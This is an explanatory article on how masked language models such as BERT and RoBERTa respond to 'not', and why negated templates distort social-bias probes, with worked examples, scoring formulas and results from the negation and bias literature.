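# How masked language models handle "not", and why negated bias prompts mislead

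## How a masked language model fills a blank, and how bias tests use this

A masked language model is a neural network that learns language by predicting hidden words from the words on both sides of them. *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (Kassner and Schütze, 2019) tested one such model, Google's BERT-large, on sentences with a blank marked [MASK]. Given "Birds can [MASK]", the model ranked "fly" first, with a probability of about 0.61. Given "Birds cannot [MASK]", it again ranked "fly" first, at about 0.74.

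The second completion is obviously false, so with birds the mistake does little harm. But researchers also use blank-filling to measure social stereotypes, where there is no known right answer to check against. If a model fills "[MASK] shouldn't be engineers" with "men", it may only be repeating its usual pairing of "men" with "engineers", which it would have produced without the "not" as well, but the result looks like a surprising attitude towards men. *An Analysis of Social Biases Present in BERT Variants Across Multiple Languages* (BehnamGhader and Milios, 2022) reports this pattern, with "men" more probable in both the original and the negated template.

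### Training on hidden words

Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, describe the training procedure that later models copied with small changes. A program splits the text into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary of 30,000, keeping common words whole and breaking rarer ones into fragments. It then selects 15% of the pieces at random, replaces 80% of these with [MASK] and 10% with a random piece, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Devlin and colleagues chose this mixture because [MASK] never appears in the tasks people use BERT for after further training, and a network that had made predictions only at that symbol would be badly prepared for ordinary text.

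The network processes the whole damaged passage at once, so its prediction at each selected position can use the words on both sides. This kind of network is called an encoder. A decoder, such as GPT-2, predicts each word only from the words before it. Hiding the selected words makes two-sided training workable, because a word could otherwise leak into its own prediction through its neighbours.

At each selected position the network computes a score *z* for every item in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

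$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

Suppose the vocabulary held only "fly", "sing" and "talk", with scores 3, 1 and 0. The exponentials of these scores are 20.1, 2.7 and 1. Dividing each by their sum, 23.8, gives probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the probability of the original piece. It ignores predictions at positions outside the selected 15%.

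After training, anyone can put a blank into a new sentence and read off a completion list, the most probable items for that blank. Sanh, Debut and colleagues (2019) report in *DistilBERT, a distilled version of BERT* that for "I think this is the beginning of a beautiful [MASK]", BERT-base gives high probability to "day" and "life", followed by a long tail that includes "future", "story" and "world".

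The probabilities always add up to one, so the model always makes a prediction. As Kassner and Schütze point out, it cannot abstain when it lacks the answer. A word can also gain probability merely because other words lost some. For example, when "can" was changed to "cannot", "sing" fell from about 0.10 to 0.03 while "fly" rose. A word's top rank shows only that it is more probable than the 30,000 others, so it doesn't establish that the finished sentence is true.

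Four model families recur in the evidence on negation. BERT has a base version with 110 million parameters (adjustable weights) and a large version with 340 million, both trained on about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. RoBERTa, built at Facebook (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019, *RoBERTa*), keeps BERT's design and two sizes but has a larger vocabulary of 50,000 items and was trained on ten times as much text, over 160 gigabytes, with news, web pages and stories added. ALBERT (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2019, *ALBERT*) was trained on BERT's text but reuses one set of weights in every layer, so its versions have from 12 to 235 million parameters. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters and half the layers of BERT-base, and was trained on the same text to reproduce BERT-base's probabilities. Agreement between DistilBERT and BERT is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between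 BERT and RoBERTa.

All four models have fixed weights from 2018 and 2019, so a test run on BERT-base in 2019 should give the same result now. The test measures BERT-base, not the much larger decoders behind today's chatbots.

### One blank holds one vocabulary item

The softmax distributes probability over vocabulary items, and each [MASK] stands for one item. BERT's tokenizer, which divides text into these items, splits "souvenir" into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", where the double hash marks a continuation. "Souvenir" therefore cannot fill a single blank, however well it suits the sentence. It could fill three blanks in a row, but its probability would then combine three predictions and would not be directly comparable to the probability of a one-item word, which comes from a single prediction.

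Researchers usually leave such words out. *What BERT is not* (2019) drops every psycholinguistic test item whose expected word is missing from BERT's single-word vocabulary. This is a bigger problem for bias research, because it removes the rarer names for groups and people. Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*, wanted to compare European American with African American first names, but found only five of the African American names on their list in BERT's vocabulary. The losses also differ between models. In one set of simple test sentences, Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that BERT's tokenizer splits 19.6% of words and RoBERTa's splits 40.3%, so a word list that works for one model may not work for the other.

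### Comparing group words at a blank

A bias probe starts from a template, a fixed sentence with a blank for a group word and a slot for a job or trait. In the simplest version, the researcher fills the slot and checks which group word the model gives more probability in the blank. Touileb (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Negation and Grammatical Tense on Bias Probes*, did this with "he" and "she" for 353 occupations and recorded only which pronoun had the higher probability.

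That comparison mixes two things. "He" may beat "she" at "[MASK] is a programmer" because of programmers, or because "he" is the likelier opening of almost any sentence of that shape. Kurita and colleagues separate the two by blanking out the job as well. They take the probability of the group word in "[MASK] is a programmer", call it *p*<sub>tgt</sub>, then its probability at the first blank of "[MASK] is a [MASK]", call it *p*<sub>prior</sub>, and compute

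$$\text{association} = \log \frac{p_{\text{tgt}}}{p_{\text{prior}}}$$

The bias score is the association for "he" minus the association for "she". Zero means no preference, and a positive number means that the job raises "he" more than "she". Some invented probabilities show what the correction does:

| Sentence | "he" | "she" | Bias score |
|---|---|---|---|
| [MASK] is a [MASK] | 0.40 | 0.16 | |
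| [MASK] is a programmer | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| [MASK] is a nurse | 0.20 | 0.15 | −0.63 |

For the programmer, the probability of "he" rises by a factor of 1.25, and that of "she" falls to 0.625 of its starting value. The logarithms of these ratios are 0.22 and −0.47, and their difference is 0.69. "He" ends up five times as probable as "she", but it was already 2.5 times as probable before any job was mentioned, so "programmer" accounts for a factor of two. For the nurse, "he" is still the most probable completion, but the score points to "she".

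Kurita and colleagues used this score to find statistically significant associations in BERT-base in all five categories they tried, including career versus family words, where an older method based on distances between word vectors found none. Their results on character traits are harder to interpret. BERT associated 80.0% of positive adjectives more strongly with "he" than with "she", but also 78.9% of negative ones. These figures would probably differ if the score measured only stereotypes about character. It seems likelier that some general tendency towards "he" remained after the correction.

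Dividing by the prior is also unreliable for rare words. BehnamGhader and Milios tried it on words for ethnic groups but abandoned it because BERT's estimates for rare words are poor. A very small *p*<sub>prior</sub> in the denominator greatly inflates the ratio, so the rarest terms dominate the results.

### Comparing whole sentences

Scoring the entire sentence avoids the limit of one item per blank. It also suits languages such as Greek, where changing the group word can force a change in the adjective. For a decoder, the sentence's probability is easy to compute by multiplying together the probability of each word given the words before it. This calculation does not work for an encoder, which predicts each word from the words on both sides.

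Salazar, Liang and colleagues (2019), in *Masked Language Model Scoring*, use a substitute, the pseudo-likelihood. They make one copy of the sentence for each word piece, hide a different piece in each copy and add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to the true pieces:

$$\mathrm{PLL}(W) = \sum_{t} \log P(w_t \mid W_{\setminus t})$$

Here *W*<sub>∖t</sub> is the sentence with piece *t* hidden. Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. The result is useful for ranking sentences, but it is not a true sentence probability, because each word helps predict its neighbours, which in turn help predict it. In "San Francisco", either word makes the other almost certain, so the pair barely lowers the score, whereas a decoder would give "San" a lower probability because it predicts that word before seeing "Francisco".

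The same thing happens inside a split word. If "souvenir" is split into "so", "##uven" and "##ir", "so" is easy to predict once the other two pieces are visible, and a surprising word gets an unsurprising score. Kauf and Ivanova correct for this by also hiding the later pieces of the same word. In their main test set, sentences with more pieces even tended to come out as *less* surprising under the uncorrected score. On a benchmark of closely matched grammatical pairs, the correction had less effect, raising BERT-base from 84.2% to 84.7% and RoBERTa-base from 85.4% to 86.7%.

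The best-known bias test of this type is CrowS-Pairs, by Nangia, Vania and colleagues (2020), in *CrowS-Pairs*. Crowdworkers wrote 1,508 pairs of sentences covering nine kinds of bias. Each pair is a minimal pair: only the words that identify the group change, as in "Shane lifted the lumber and swung his ax" against "Jenny lifted the lumber and swung her ax". If *M* stands for the changed words ("Shane", "his") and *U* for the shared ones, the score is

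$$\text{score}(S) = \sum_{u \in U} \log P(u \mid U_{\setminus u}, M)$$

The group words stay visible and the model never has to predict them, so it does not matter that "John" is more common than "Shaniqua". Kurita and colleagues instead divide out the effect of word frequency.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model gives 0.9 to "is", 0.8 to "a" and 0.02 to "nurse" when each is hidden in turn in "She is a nurse". In "He is a nurse", the first two probabilities are the same, but "nurse" gets 0.005. The logarithms sum to −4.24 for "She" and −5.63 for "He". The first sum is higher, so this pair counts as one in which the model favours the stereotype. The test score is the percentage of such pairs, and 50% is the ideal. BERT-base scored 60.5%, RoBERTa-large 64.1% and the largest ALBERT 67.0%. The score ignores the size of the gap, so a pair whose sums differ by 0.01 counts as much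 as this one.

Kaneko and Bollegala (2021), in *Unmasking the Mask*, object that hiding a word throws away information and changes the context at every step. They found that under the CrowS-Pairs procedure, BERT's top prediction was the hidden word only 63% of the time, and ALBERT's 56%. They prefer to leave the whole sentence visible and measure the probability the model gives each word. RoBERTa then predicts over 99% of the words correctly, though this is less impressive because each word is already in the input.

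### Where the negation can sit

When "not" is in the template but away from the blank, the model still compares group words. Touileb's templates pair "[pronoun] works as a/an [occupation]" with "[pronoun] does not work as a/an [occupation]" and hide the pronoun. But "not" doesn't always deny that the person has the job. *The SAME score* (2022) lists "[MASK] does not like being a" and "[MASK] never wanted to be a", each followed by an occupation, among ordinary affirmative training templates. Someone who does not like being a nurse is still a nurse, so a model that gave the same pronoun with and without "not" might not be making a mistake.

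The two kinds of score also treat such a "not" differently. If one applies Kurita and colleagues' method to "[MASK] is not a programmer", the prior comes from "[MASK] is not a [MASK]". Both contain "not", so any general effect it has on pronouns cancels. In a CrowS-Pairs score, "not" is one of the shared words, so the procedure masks it too at one step and adds the logarithm of its probability to the total. The benchmark does contain negated sentences, including a printed example on physical appearance whose meaning depends on the word "never".

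The hidden word can also be the negation. The researcher keeps the group and the trait visible, as in "Women are [MASK] engineers", and compares "not" with an alternative such as "often". *Investigating BERT's Knowledge of Language* (2019) uses this layout to test grammar, masking the one word that differs between two sentences and checking which version gets more probability. Bao (2024), in *The Fill-Mask Association Test (FMAT)*, likewise compares chosen words at the blank of a purpose-built sentence. Such a comparison is one way to repair a negated probe.

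Finally, negation can be part of a word, as in "irrelevant" or "unhappy" (affixal negation). If the tokenizer keeps such a word whole, the model can fill a blank with it, which creates a double negative in a template containing "not". For example, "The nurse is not [MASK]" filled with "unhappy" means that the nurse is fairly happy. If the tokenizer splits the word, it cannot fill a single blank, and in a sentence score its pieces make each other easier to predict, as with "souvenir".

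## What training rewards, and what a correct answer to a negated prompt would be

A model that fills "Birds cannot [MASK]" with "fly" produces a false sentence, but it may still be doing roughly what its training rewarded, because training does not check whether the finished sentence is true.

### Why hidden words give a weak signal about "not"

The penalty for each hidden word, called the loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the word the writer used. Over a large body of text, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each word appears in each context. The target for "Birds cannot [MASK]" is therefore the mix of words that people write after "Birds cannot". "Fly" could well be common there, because writers have reason to mention flightless birds such as penguins and ostriches.

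Research on word meaning ran into a version of this problem before BERT. Distributional semantics represents a word by the words that tend to occur around it. In *There Is No Logical Negation Here, But There Are Alternatives*, Kruszewski, Paperno and colleagues point out that a predicate and its negation tend to occur in very similar contexts, so their representations are very similar too. "The soup is hot" and "The soup is not hot" both occur near words like "bowl", "spoon" and "waiter". If the program hides "spoon" in such a passage, the "not" hardly helps the network recover it.

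Some invented figures illustrate how much a network gains in training by taking account of "not". Suppose that writers complete affirmed sentences about birds with "fly" 60% of the time, "sing" 30% and "swim" 10%, and negated ones with "fly" 50%, "sing" 20% and "swim" 30%, and that one sentence in seven is negated. A network that matches both sets of percentages has an average loss of 0.917. A network that gives the same blended probabilities with and without "not" has a loss of 0.935, only 2% higher. A network that has learned nothing about birds and spreads its probability evenly over a hundred verbs has a loss of 4.6, so nearly all of the possible improvement in this example comes from learning the topic.

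Learning "not" would reduce the training loss more if negated and affirmed sentences had more different completions, and a network trained on billions of words can learn from a small reduction. So the argument predicts that networks will learn "not" slowly and patchily, but it doesn't rule out that a network trained this way could learn it.

Sometimes the hidden word is "not" itself. Grammar often makes it easy to predict, as in "She does [MASK] like it", where few other words fit. In "She is [MASK] happy", the network needs the surrounding text, which does carry some information. In *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, Tan and Blanco (2026) trained a simple classifier on about 6,000 examples to predict from one sentence whether the next would contain a negation, and it did better than chance. That is a low bar, and they also conclude from earlier studies that standard training leaves negation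 "not quite acquired".

BERT was also trained to judge whether one sentence followed another in the source text. The wrong candidates were random sentences, so the model could usually identify them by a change of topic. Rezaei and Blanco (2025) suggest in *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* that this task lacked a useful signal because it had no pairs in which adding or removing a negation decides whether the text makes sense. For example, after "The computer screen stayed blank", "It didn't display any images" is a sensible continuation and "It displayed some images" is not, although the topic is the same. This is a hypothesis about why BERT handles negation poorly. RoBERTa's developers dropped the sentence-pair task, so its only training signal came from predicting hidden words.

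Decoders also learn by predicting words in real text, so the argument should apply to them too. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) found that recent large language models repeated their answer when the question was negated in 37–71% of cases on their benchmark, for example by answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?".

### How often English text contains negation

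If negation were rare, its rarity would be a simpler explanation. The counts do not support this. Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020), in *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, ran an automatic detector over several large collections of English:

| Text | Sentences with a negation |
|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 8.7% |
| Online book reviews | 22.6% |
| Spoken conversation | 27.4% |
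| Books from Project Gutenberg | 28.5% |
| Online film reviews | 29.0% |
| Written conversation | 29.9% |

*Using Structured Representation and Data* (2019) also counted negation, using a word list, and found it in 26% of 89,552 customer-service tweets, which fits the figures for conversation.

BERT's training text consisted of about 2.5 billion words of Wikipedia and 0.8 billion words of books. Weighting the table's figures for Wikipedia and books by those amounts suggests that about 13.5% of its sentences, or one in seven, were negated. This estimate is rough, since BERT's books came from a different collection and Wikipedia's sentences may be longer. At around 22 words a sentence, the training text would have contained some 20 million negated sentences.

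How people choose what to negate matters more than how often they do it. Someone describing a photograph could truthfully say that almost anything in the world is not in it. *Pragmatic factors in image description* (2016) searched Flickr30K, a collection of photographs with five descriptions each, for negations and found only 896 sentences, 31 of them false hits. In 86% of the photographs that had any negated description, only one of the five descriptions contained a negation. A description such as "a man with no shirt on" makes sense because people expect men to wear shirts.

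The labelled data sets that researchers use to train models further for particular tasks also give little reward for attention to "not". Hossain and colleagues examined 100 negated examples from each of three data sets for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. They called a negation unimportant if removing it left the correct answer unchanged. By this test, 76% of the negations in RTE were unimportant, as were 48% in SNLI and 52% in MNLI. Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, applied the test to other tasks and found that 97.7% of the negations in QNLI, a set of question-and-answer pairs, were unimportant. After training on QNLI, RoBERTa scored 0.92 on the examples where the negation was unimportant and 0.67 where it mattered. The 0.67 comes from only about 20 examples,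 but scores also fell by between 9% and 33% in the four other tasks that allowed the comparison.

### What could follow "A robin is not a"

In "A robin is a [MASK]", "bird" is a good completion. Adding "not" makes that completion false, so the probability of "bird" should fall, but BERT-large still ranks it near the top. It is much harder to say which word should replace "bird".

Logically, almost any noun correctly completes "A robin is not a ___", including "senator" and "teapot". Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, contrast two readings of "not red". On the logical reading, it covers everything that isn't red. In a model built on word use, one expects it to stay close to other things of the same kind, such as the other colours. *Conversational Negation using Worldly Context in Compositional Distributional Semantics* (2021) raises the same difficulty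 for a method that represents "not apple" by directions perpendicular to "apple". Apples and oranges have a lot in common, so their representations are unlikely to be perpendicular, and the method would remove much of "orange" along with "apple". But in conversation, a person who says "That's not an apple" may be looking at something like an orange.

The number of sensible alternatives also varies from word to word. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, use the example of "not gas", which has few alternatives, and which a model could represent by promoting liquids and solids. For "not a bird", the alternatives include every other kind of animal, and possibly "penguin" too, since a robin is not a penguin.

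A common way to score negated prompts is to count any completion except the original word as correct. Rezaei and Blanco describe this rule for Kassner and Schütze's negated test set. It avoids having to choose a replacement word, but it accepts some false sentences. For example, "A robin is not an animal" counts as correct because the original word was "bird".

A model that has responded well can also fail the rule. Suppose "bird" falls from 0.90 to 0.02 when "not" is added, and the remaining 0.98 spreads evenly over a thousand other nouns. Each of these gets less than 0.001, so "bird" still ranks first. For a negated sentence, the change in the original word's probability is therefore more informative than which word ranks first.

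### The right answer to "[MASK] is not a nurse"

The blank in a bias probe has only a few relevant completions, usually two, and the correct probability of each can be calculated. Suppose that 1 in 50 women and 1 in 500 men are nurses, and that "he" and "she" are equally common. Among 500 women and 500 men, there would be ten female nurses and one male nurse, so the correct odds for "[MASK] is a nurse" are 10 to 1 in favour of "she", a probability of about 91%.

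The other 490 women and 499 men are not nurses, and women make up 49.5% of this group. A model should therefore give "he" and "she" almost equal probability in "[MASK] is not a nurse".

A model that still favours "she" by 10 to 1 is wrong, because it treats "not a nurse" as if it meant "a nurse". A model that switches to favouring "he" by 10 to 1 is also wrong, because it treats not being a nurse as strong evidence of being a man, when 98% of the women are not nurses either.

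The same calculation works for any trait. If a share *a* of women and a share *b* of men have it, then

$$\frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{trait})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{trait})} = \frac{a}{b}, \qquad \frac{P(\text{she} \mid \text{no trait})}{P(\text{he} \mid \text{no trait})} = \frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

When the trait is rare in both groups, 1 − *a* and 1 − *b* are both close to 1, and so is their ratio. The answer changes as the trait becomes more common:

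| Women with the trait | Men with the trait | "She" in the affirmed sentence | "She" in the negated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2% | 90.9% | 49.5% |
| 50% | 10% | 83.3% | 35.7% |
| 80% | 20% | 80.0% | 20.0% |

An exact reversal requires (1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*) to equal *b*/*a*. If the two shares differ, this happens only when they add up to 100%, as in the last row. The shares for long hair might add up to nearly 100% in some places, but the shares for a single occupation are far from that total. Some bias researchers have nonetheless expected probabilities to invert, and BehnamGhader and Milios treat it as a contradiction when "men" leads both with and without "not".

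That verdict is also too quick because the two group words are rarely equally common. In the invented example used earlier to explain the log probability ratio, "he" had a probability of 0.40 before any job was mentioned and "she" had 0.16. Given those probabilities and the shares of nurses above, a correct model should favor "she" by 4 to 1 in "[MASK] is a nurse". In "[MASK] is not a nurse", it should favor "he" with about 72%, against 71% before the job was mentioned. The top pronoun should therefore change from "she" to "he", even though this looks like a full reversal. For an engineer, the same general lead for "he" could correctly keep the male word on top in both sentences.

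"Near balance" therefore means near the model's usual balance between the two words. Kurita and colleagues account for that balance by dividing by the prior. If we subtract the score for "he" from the score for "she", the ideal model would get 2.30 for "is a nurse" and −0.02 for "is not a nurse", whichever pronoun is more common overall.

### Why people say "not"

The calculation treats each sentence as a description of someone picked at random from the population, but real sentences aren't written that way. For example, hardly anybody writes "He is not a nurse" about a randomly chosen man.

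Linguists hold that people mainly use negation in ordinary language to deny something that somebody has said or that the context suggests. For example, people are more likely to remark that a train was not late this morning if it is usually late, as *The Negation Bias in Stereotype Maintenance* (Beukeboom, Burgers and colleagues, 2019) points out. The psychologist Peter Wason called such a setting a context of plausible denial. Experiments have found that the extra time people normally need to understand a negated sentence disappears when the context is suitable.

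This changes the expected answer in the nurse example. Suppose people write "not a nurse" only about someone who might be mistaken for one, which is true of 1 in 10 of the 490 women who are not nurses but 1 in 100 of the 499 men. The text would then contain about 49 such sentences with "she" for every 5 with "he", so "she" would fill the blank 91% of the time, the same as in the affirmed sentence. A model that had learned this pattern of writing perfectly would show no change of preference when "not" was added.

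Affirmative templates have a related problem. Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, argue that writers leave expected facts unstated, so a template that states them can produce unrealistic bias scores. A negated template is also odd because it denies something that nobody in the context has suggested.

Social psychologists have tested whether stereotypes supply the expectation that a negation denies. Beukeboom, Finkenauer and Wigboldus (2010), in *The Negation Bias*, proposed that people use more negations when they describe behaviour that goes against a stereotype. In one of their experiments, all in Dutch, participants chose the more natural of two sentences, such as "The rock musician did not leave a messy hotel room" and "The rock musician left a neat hotel room". They picked the negated version more often for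 a rock musician than for a cleaner, although the behaviour was identical. In another, participants described in their own words a man or a woman who did jazz ballet or played rugby, and used more negations when the sport did not fit the stereotype. In a further experiment, people who read a negated description inferred that the behaviour was an exception, and attributed it more to circumstances than to character.

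The 2019 study repeated the rating experiment in five languages with 693 adults. Each participant read 24 sentences about a person's behaviour, such as a professor scoring high on an IQ test. For each sentence, they rated two descriptions of the person, in this case "He is not stupid" and "He is smart", from 1 (very inappropriate) to 7 (very appropriate). The study paired the same behaviours with people for whom they were stereotypical and people for whom they were not.

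| Language | Participants | Rating of "not" when the behaviour fits the stereotype | Rating of "not" when it does not | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch | 234 | 4.58 | 4.71 | 0.02 |
| English | 111 | 4.86 | 4.98 | 0.05 |
| Finnish | 111 | 4.47 | 4.61 | 0.03 |
| Hungarian | 115 | 3.94 | 4.37 | 0.31 |
| Serbian | 122 | 4.15 | 4.53 | 0.19 |

The effect size is the share of otherwise unexplained variation associated with the combination of stereotype and wording. In all five languages, participants rated the negated description as more appropriate for unexpected behaviour. But the differences are small, from 0.12 to 0.43 on a seven-point scale, and every effect size is below the 0.46 of the original Dutch experiment. In Finnish, the combined effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. Two earlier attempts in English had failed to confirm the hypothesis,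 which Beukeboom and colleagues attribute to a translation that asked whether descriptions were "applicable" instead of "appropriate". That may be right, but it suggests that the English result is fragile.

The reason for the bias is also unsettled. If people use negation to mark surprise, a negated description should seem better to them the more unexpected they find the behaviour. This pattern held in Hungarian and Serbian but not in the other three languages. Another possibility is that a label such as "junkie" brings "deceitful" to mind, so speakers use "deceitful" even when they have to negate it.

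Either way, the habit puts stereotypes into negated text. Describing an honest drug user as "not deceitful" still places the group next to the stereotypical trait. The pair then appears in training text both with and without "not", which makes a model even less likely to learn to separate the two cases. The ratings don't measure how often this happens in the books and web pages that models learn from, so we can't use them to correct the percentage for the nurse.

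### Testing language models for the negation bias

An unchanged preference at "[MASK] is not a nurse" could thus mean either that the model barely responds to "not" or that it has learned when people use the word. Wang, Sommerauer and Bloem (2025), in *The Negation Bias in Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on which explanation is more likely. They built a set of stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, in affirmed and negated form, and measured the perplexity of each sentence under eight language models.

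Perplexity measures how unlikely a text is under a model. For a decoder, it is the inverse of the sentence's probability, adjusted for length. If a model gives the three words of a sentence probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. A model with the human habit should give a negation lower perplexity when the behaviour described breaks a stereotype than when it fits one.

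The decoders in the experiment showed this bias. Wang and colleagues found no evidence of it in the encoders.

Part of the difference between the two kinds of model could come from the measure, because an encoder has no perplexity in the ordinary sense and needs a substitute such as the pseudo-likelihood. With only eight models split between two designs, an effect as small as the one in English speakers would also be easy to miss.

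Still, the result weakens the pragmatic defence of masked language models. If they kept "she" in the negated sentence because they had learned how people use denials, that training should also have lowered their perplexity for negations that break a stereotype. Weak sensitivity to "not" more likely explains their behaviour. The question is more open for decoders, because an unchanged preference could partly reflect a pattern learned from human writing.

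## Factual tests with the blank after "not"

Facts are a convenient way to test for weak sensitivity to "not", because anyone can check whether a robin is a bird. If adding "not" hardly changes a model's completions about birds and capital cities, there is little reason to expect it to have more effect in sentences about social groups.

### Robins and trees

Allyson Ettinger based the negation test in *What BERT is not* on a 1983 experiment with human readers by Ira Fischler and colleagues. They measured the N400, an electrical response in the brain about 400 milliseconds after a person sees a word, whose strength reflects how well the word fits what came before. The N400 indicated that readers expected "bird" more than "tree" after "A robin is a", and also after "A robin is not a", where "bird" makes the sentence false. A model that relies on the association between "robin" and "bird" should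 make the same mistake.

Fischler's materials consist of 18 nouns and nine categories. Ettinger replaced one noun, the ambiguous "bass", with "salmon", then paired each noun with its own category and with a wrong one, both with and without "not", giving 72 sentences. Ettinger also put a full stop after the blank, so that BERT would predict a final word rather than the start of a longer phrase. When Lialin, Zhao and colleagues (2022) reran Ettinger's tests in *Life after BERT*, BERT's accuracy on one of them, about common sense, was 52.9% with the full stop and 3% without it.

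Ettinger scored the affirmed sentences in two ways. The first was to check whether the right category was among the five most probable completions, and it was for all 18 nouns in both sizes of BERT. The category ranked first for only 38.9% of the nouns in BERT-base and 44.4% in BERT-large, but in every other case the top completion repeated the noun, as in "A daisy is a daisy". This check makes no sense for "A robin is not a [MASK]", because too many words could follow. The second method, which works for both affirmed and negated sentences, compares the probabilities of the two prepared words and counts the item as correct if the word that makes the sentence true is more probable.

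On this comparison, both sizes of BERT scored 100% on the affirmative sentences and 0% on the negated ones. For every noun, both gave the noun's own category a higher probability than the wrong category, with or without "not" in the sentence. BERT-large's five most probable completions for "A robin is not a [MASK]" were "robin", "bird", "penguin", "man" and "fly".

The result is stark, but it comes from only 18 nouns. A model that got 15% of such sentences right in general would still score zero on 18 of them about one time in twenty. The comparison is also harsh, because "tree" starts from a tiny probability, and "bird" could become much less likely and still rank above it. The 0% therefore doesn't measure how far the probability of "bird" fell, but its second place in BERT-large's list suggests that it did not fall far.

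### More natural sentences

In 2008, Mante Nieuwland and Gina Kuperberg tested readers on negated sentences that a person might plausibly say, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very easy", and on less natural ones, such as "Vitamins and proteins are not very bad". Ettinger gave BERT 16 of these sentence frames, again with a true and a false ending for each. The table shows how often BERT assigned the true ending the higher probability.

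| Model | Natural, affirmed | Natural, negated | Less natural, affirmed | Less natural, negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 62.5% | 87.5% | 75.0% | 0% |
| BERT-large | 75.0% | 100% | 75.0% | 0% |

Every figure is a multiple of 12.5%, so each seems to be based on eight sentences. Even so, a change from 0% to 100% is hard to attribute to chance. Ettinger doubts that naturalness itself helps BERT, and suggests that sentences like the natural ones are more frequent in its training text.

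An even simpler habit could produce the same numbers. The negated sentence about smokers is true with "easy", and the one about vitamins is true with "bad". English speakers probably say "not very easy" and "not very good" much more often than "not very difficult" and "not very bad". Suppose a model always favours the more positive adjective after "not very". If the other sentences resemble these two, it would get all the natural negated sentences right and all the less natural ones wrong, which is exactly how BERT-large scored. The model would have learned which adjectives tend to follow "not very" without learning that "not" reverses a claim.

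BERT-large's completion lists are consistent with this. For "Most smokers find that quitting is very [MASK]", the top two completions are "difficult" and "easy". When "isn't" replaces "is", the top two are "effective" and "easy", and "difficult" is still fourth. For a prompt about a fast food dinner on a first date, "nice", "good" and "romantic" are among the top five both with and without the negation.

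So a researcher who tries a few everyday sentences could easily conclude that BERT handles "not" well. But BERT may not do as well on bias templates, whose wording is usually stiff and closer to that of the robin sentences.

### Forty thousand negated facts

Kassner and Schütze tested many more facts, starting from LAMA, a collection of fill-in questions that Fabio Petroni and colleagues built in 2019 to measure a language model's factual knowledge. Most of the questions come from templates such as "X was born in Y". A program fills each template with entries from a database, then hides the answer. Kassner and Schütze inserted a negation into each template by hand. They did the same for sentences from ConceptNet, a collection of common-sense facts, keeping only those that were easy to negate, and for 305 reworded questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension data set.

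This produced 42,867 negated questions, but 39,566 of them come from just 44 templates. If BERT responds oddly to the wording of one template, the same problem recurs in hundreds or thousands of questions.

Kassner and Schütze used two measures to compare the model's completions for each original question and its negated version. The rank correlation measures how similarly the model ranks words for the two versions, and is 100% if the rankings are identical. The overlap is the percentage of pairs in which the same word ranks first for both versions.

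| Type of fact | Questions | BERT-base: correlation | BERT-base: overlap | BERT-large: correlation | BERT-large: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place of birth | 2,937 | 89.3% | 11.2% | 88.3% | 20.1% |
| Date of birth | 1,825 | 70.4% | 0.1% | 56.8% | 0.3% |
| Place of death | 765 | 89.8% | 21.7% | 87.0% | 13.2% |
| Wikidata, one subject to one answer | 937 | 71.5% | 35.7% | 47.2% | 22.7% |
| Wikidata, many subjects to one answer | 20,006 | 87.4% | 52.1% | 84.8% | 45.0% |
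| Wikidata, many subjects to many answers | 13,096 | 91.9% | 58.8% | 88.9% | 54.2% |
| ConceptNet | 2,996 | 89.9% | 34.9% | 88.6% | 31.3% |
| SQuAD | 305 | 89.5% | 42.9% | 86.5% | 41.9% |

They also tested three models that are not masked language models: Transformer-XL, a decoder, and two versions of ELMo, an older design that combines a left-to-right and a right-to-left network. These generally did worse than BERT. The ELMo version trained on more text repeated its top answer for 89.4% of the questions in the largest group.

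Kassner and Schütze take high values on both measures as a sign that a model does not understand negation. The rank correlation can't carry that weight. Take "Anatoly Alexine was born in the city of [MASK]", where the answer is Moscow. An ideal model would push "Moscow" to the very bottom of its list when "not" is added and could leave every other word in the same order, since the other cities are still the sensible candidates. With a list of *n* words, the rank correlation would then be

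$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6}{n+1}$$

For 30,000 words this is 0.9998. So a model that handled the negation perfectly could score higher than any figure in the table.

One of the paper's reviewers also doubted the measure, so Kassner and Schütze compared pairs of affirmed questions with different answers, such as those about Einstein's and Newton's birthplaces. The correlations were generally lower than those between a question and its negation, which shows that changing the person alters the ranking more than adding "not" does. However, an ideal model could show the same pattern.

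The overlap is easier to interpret. If we weight the table by the number of questions, BERT-base repeated its top answer in about 47% of pairs and BERT-large in about 42%. The top answer therefore changed in slightly more than half of pairs, so neither model ignored "not" altogether.

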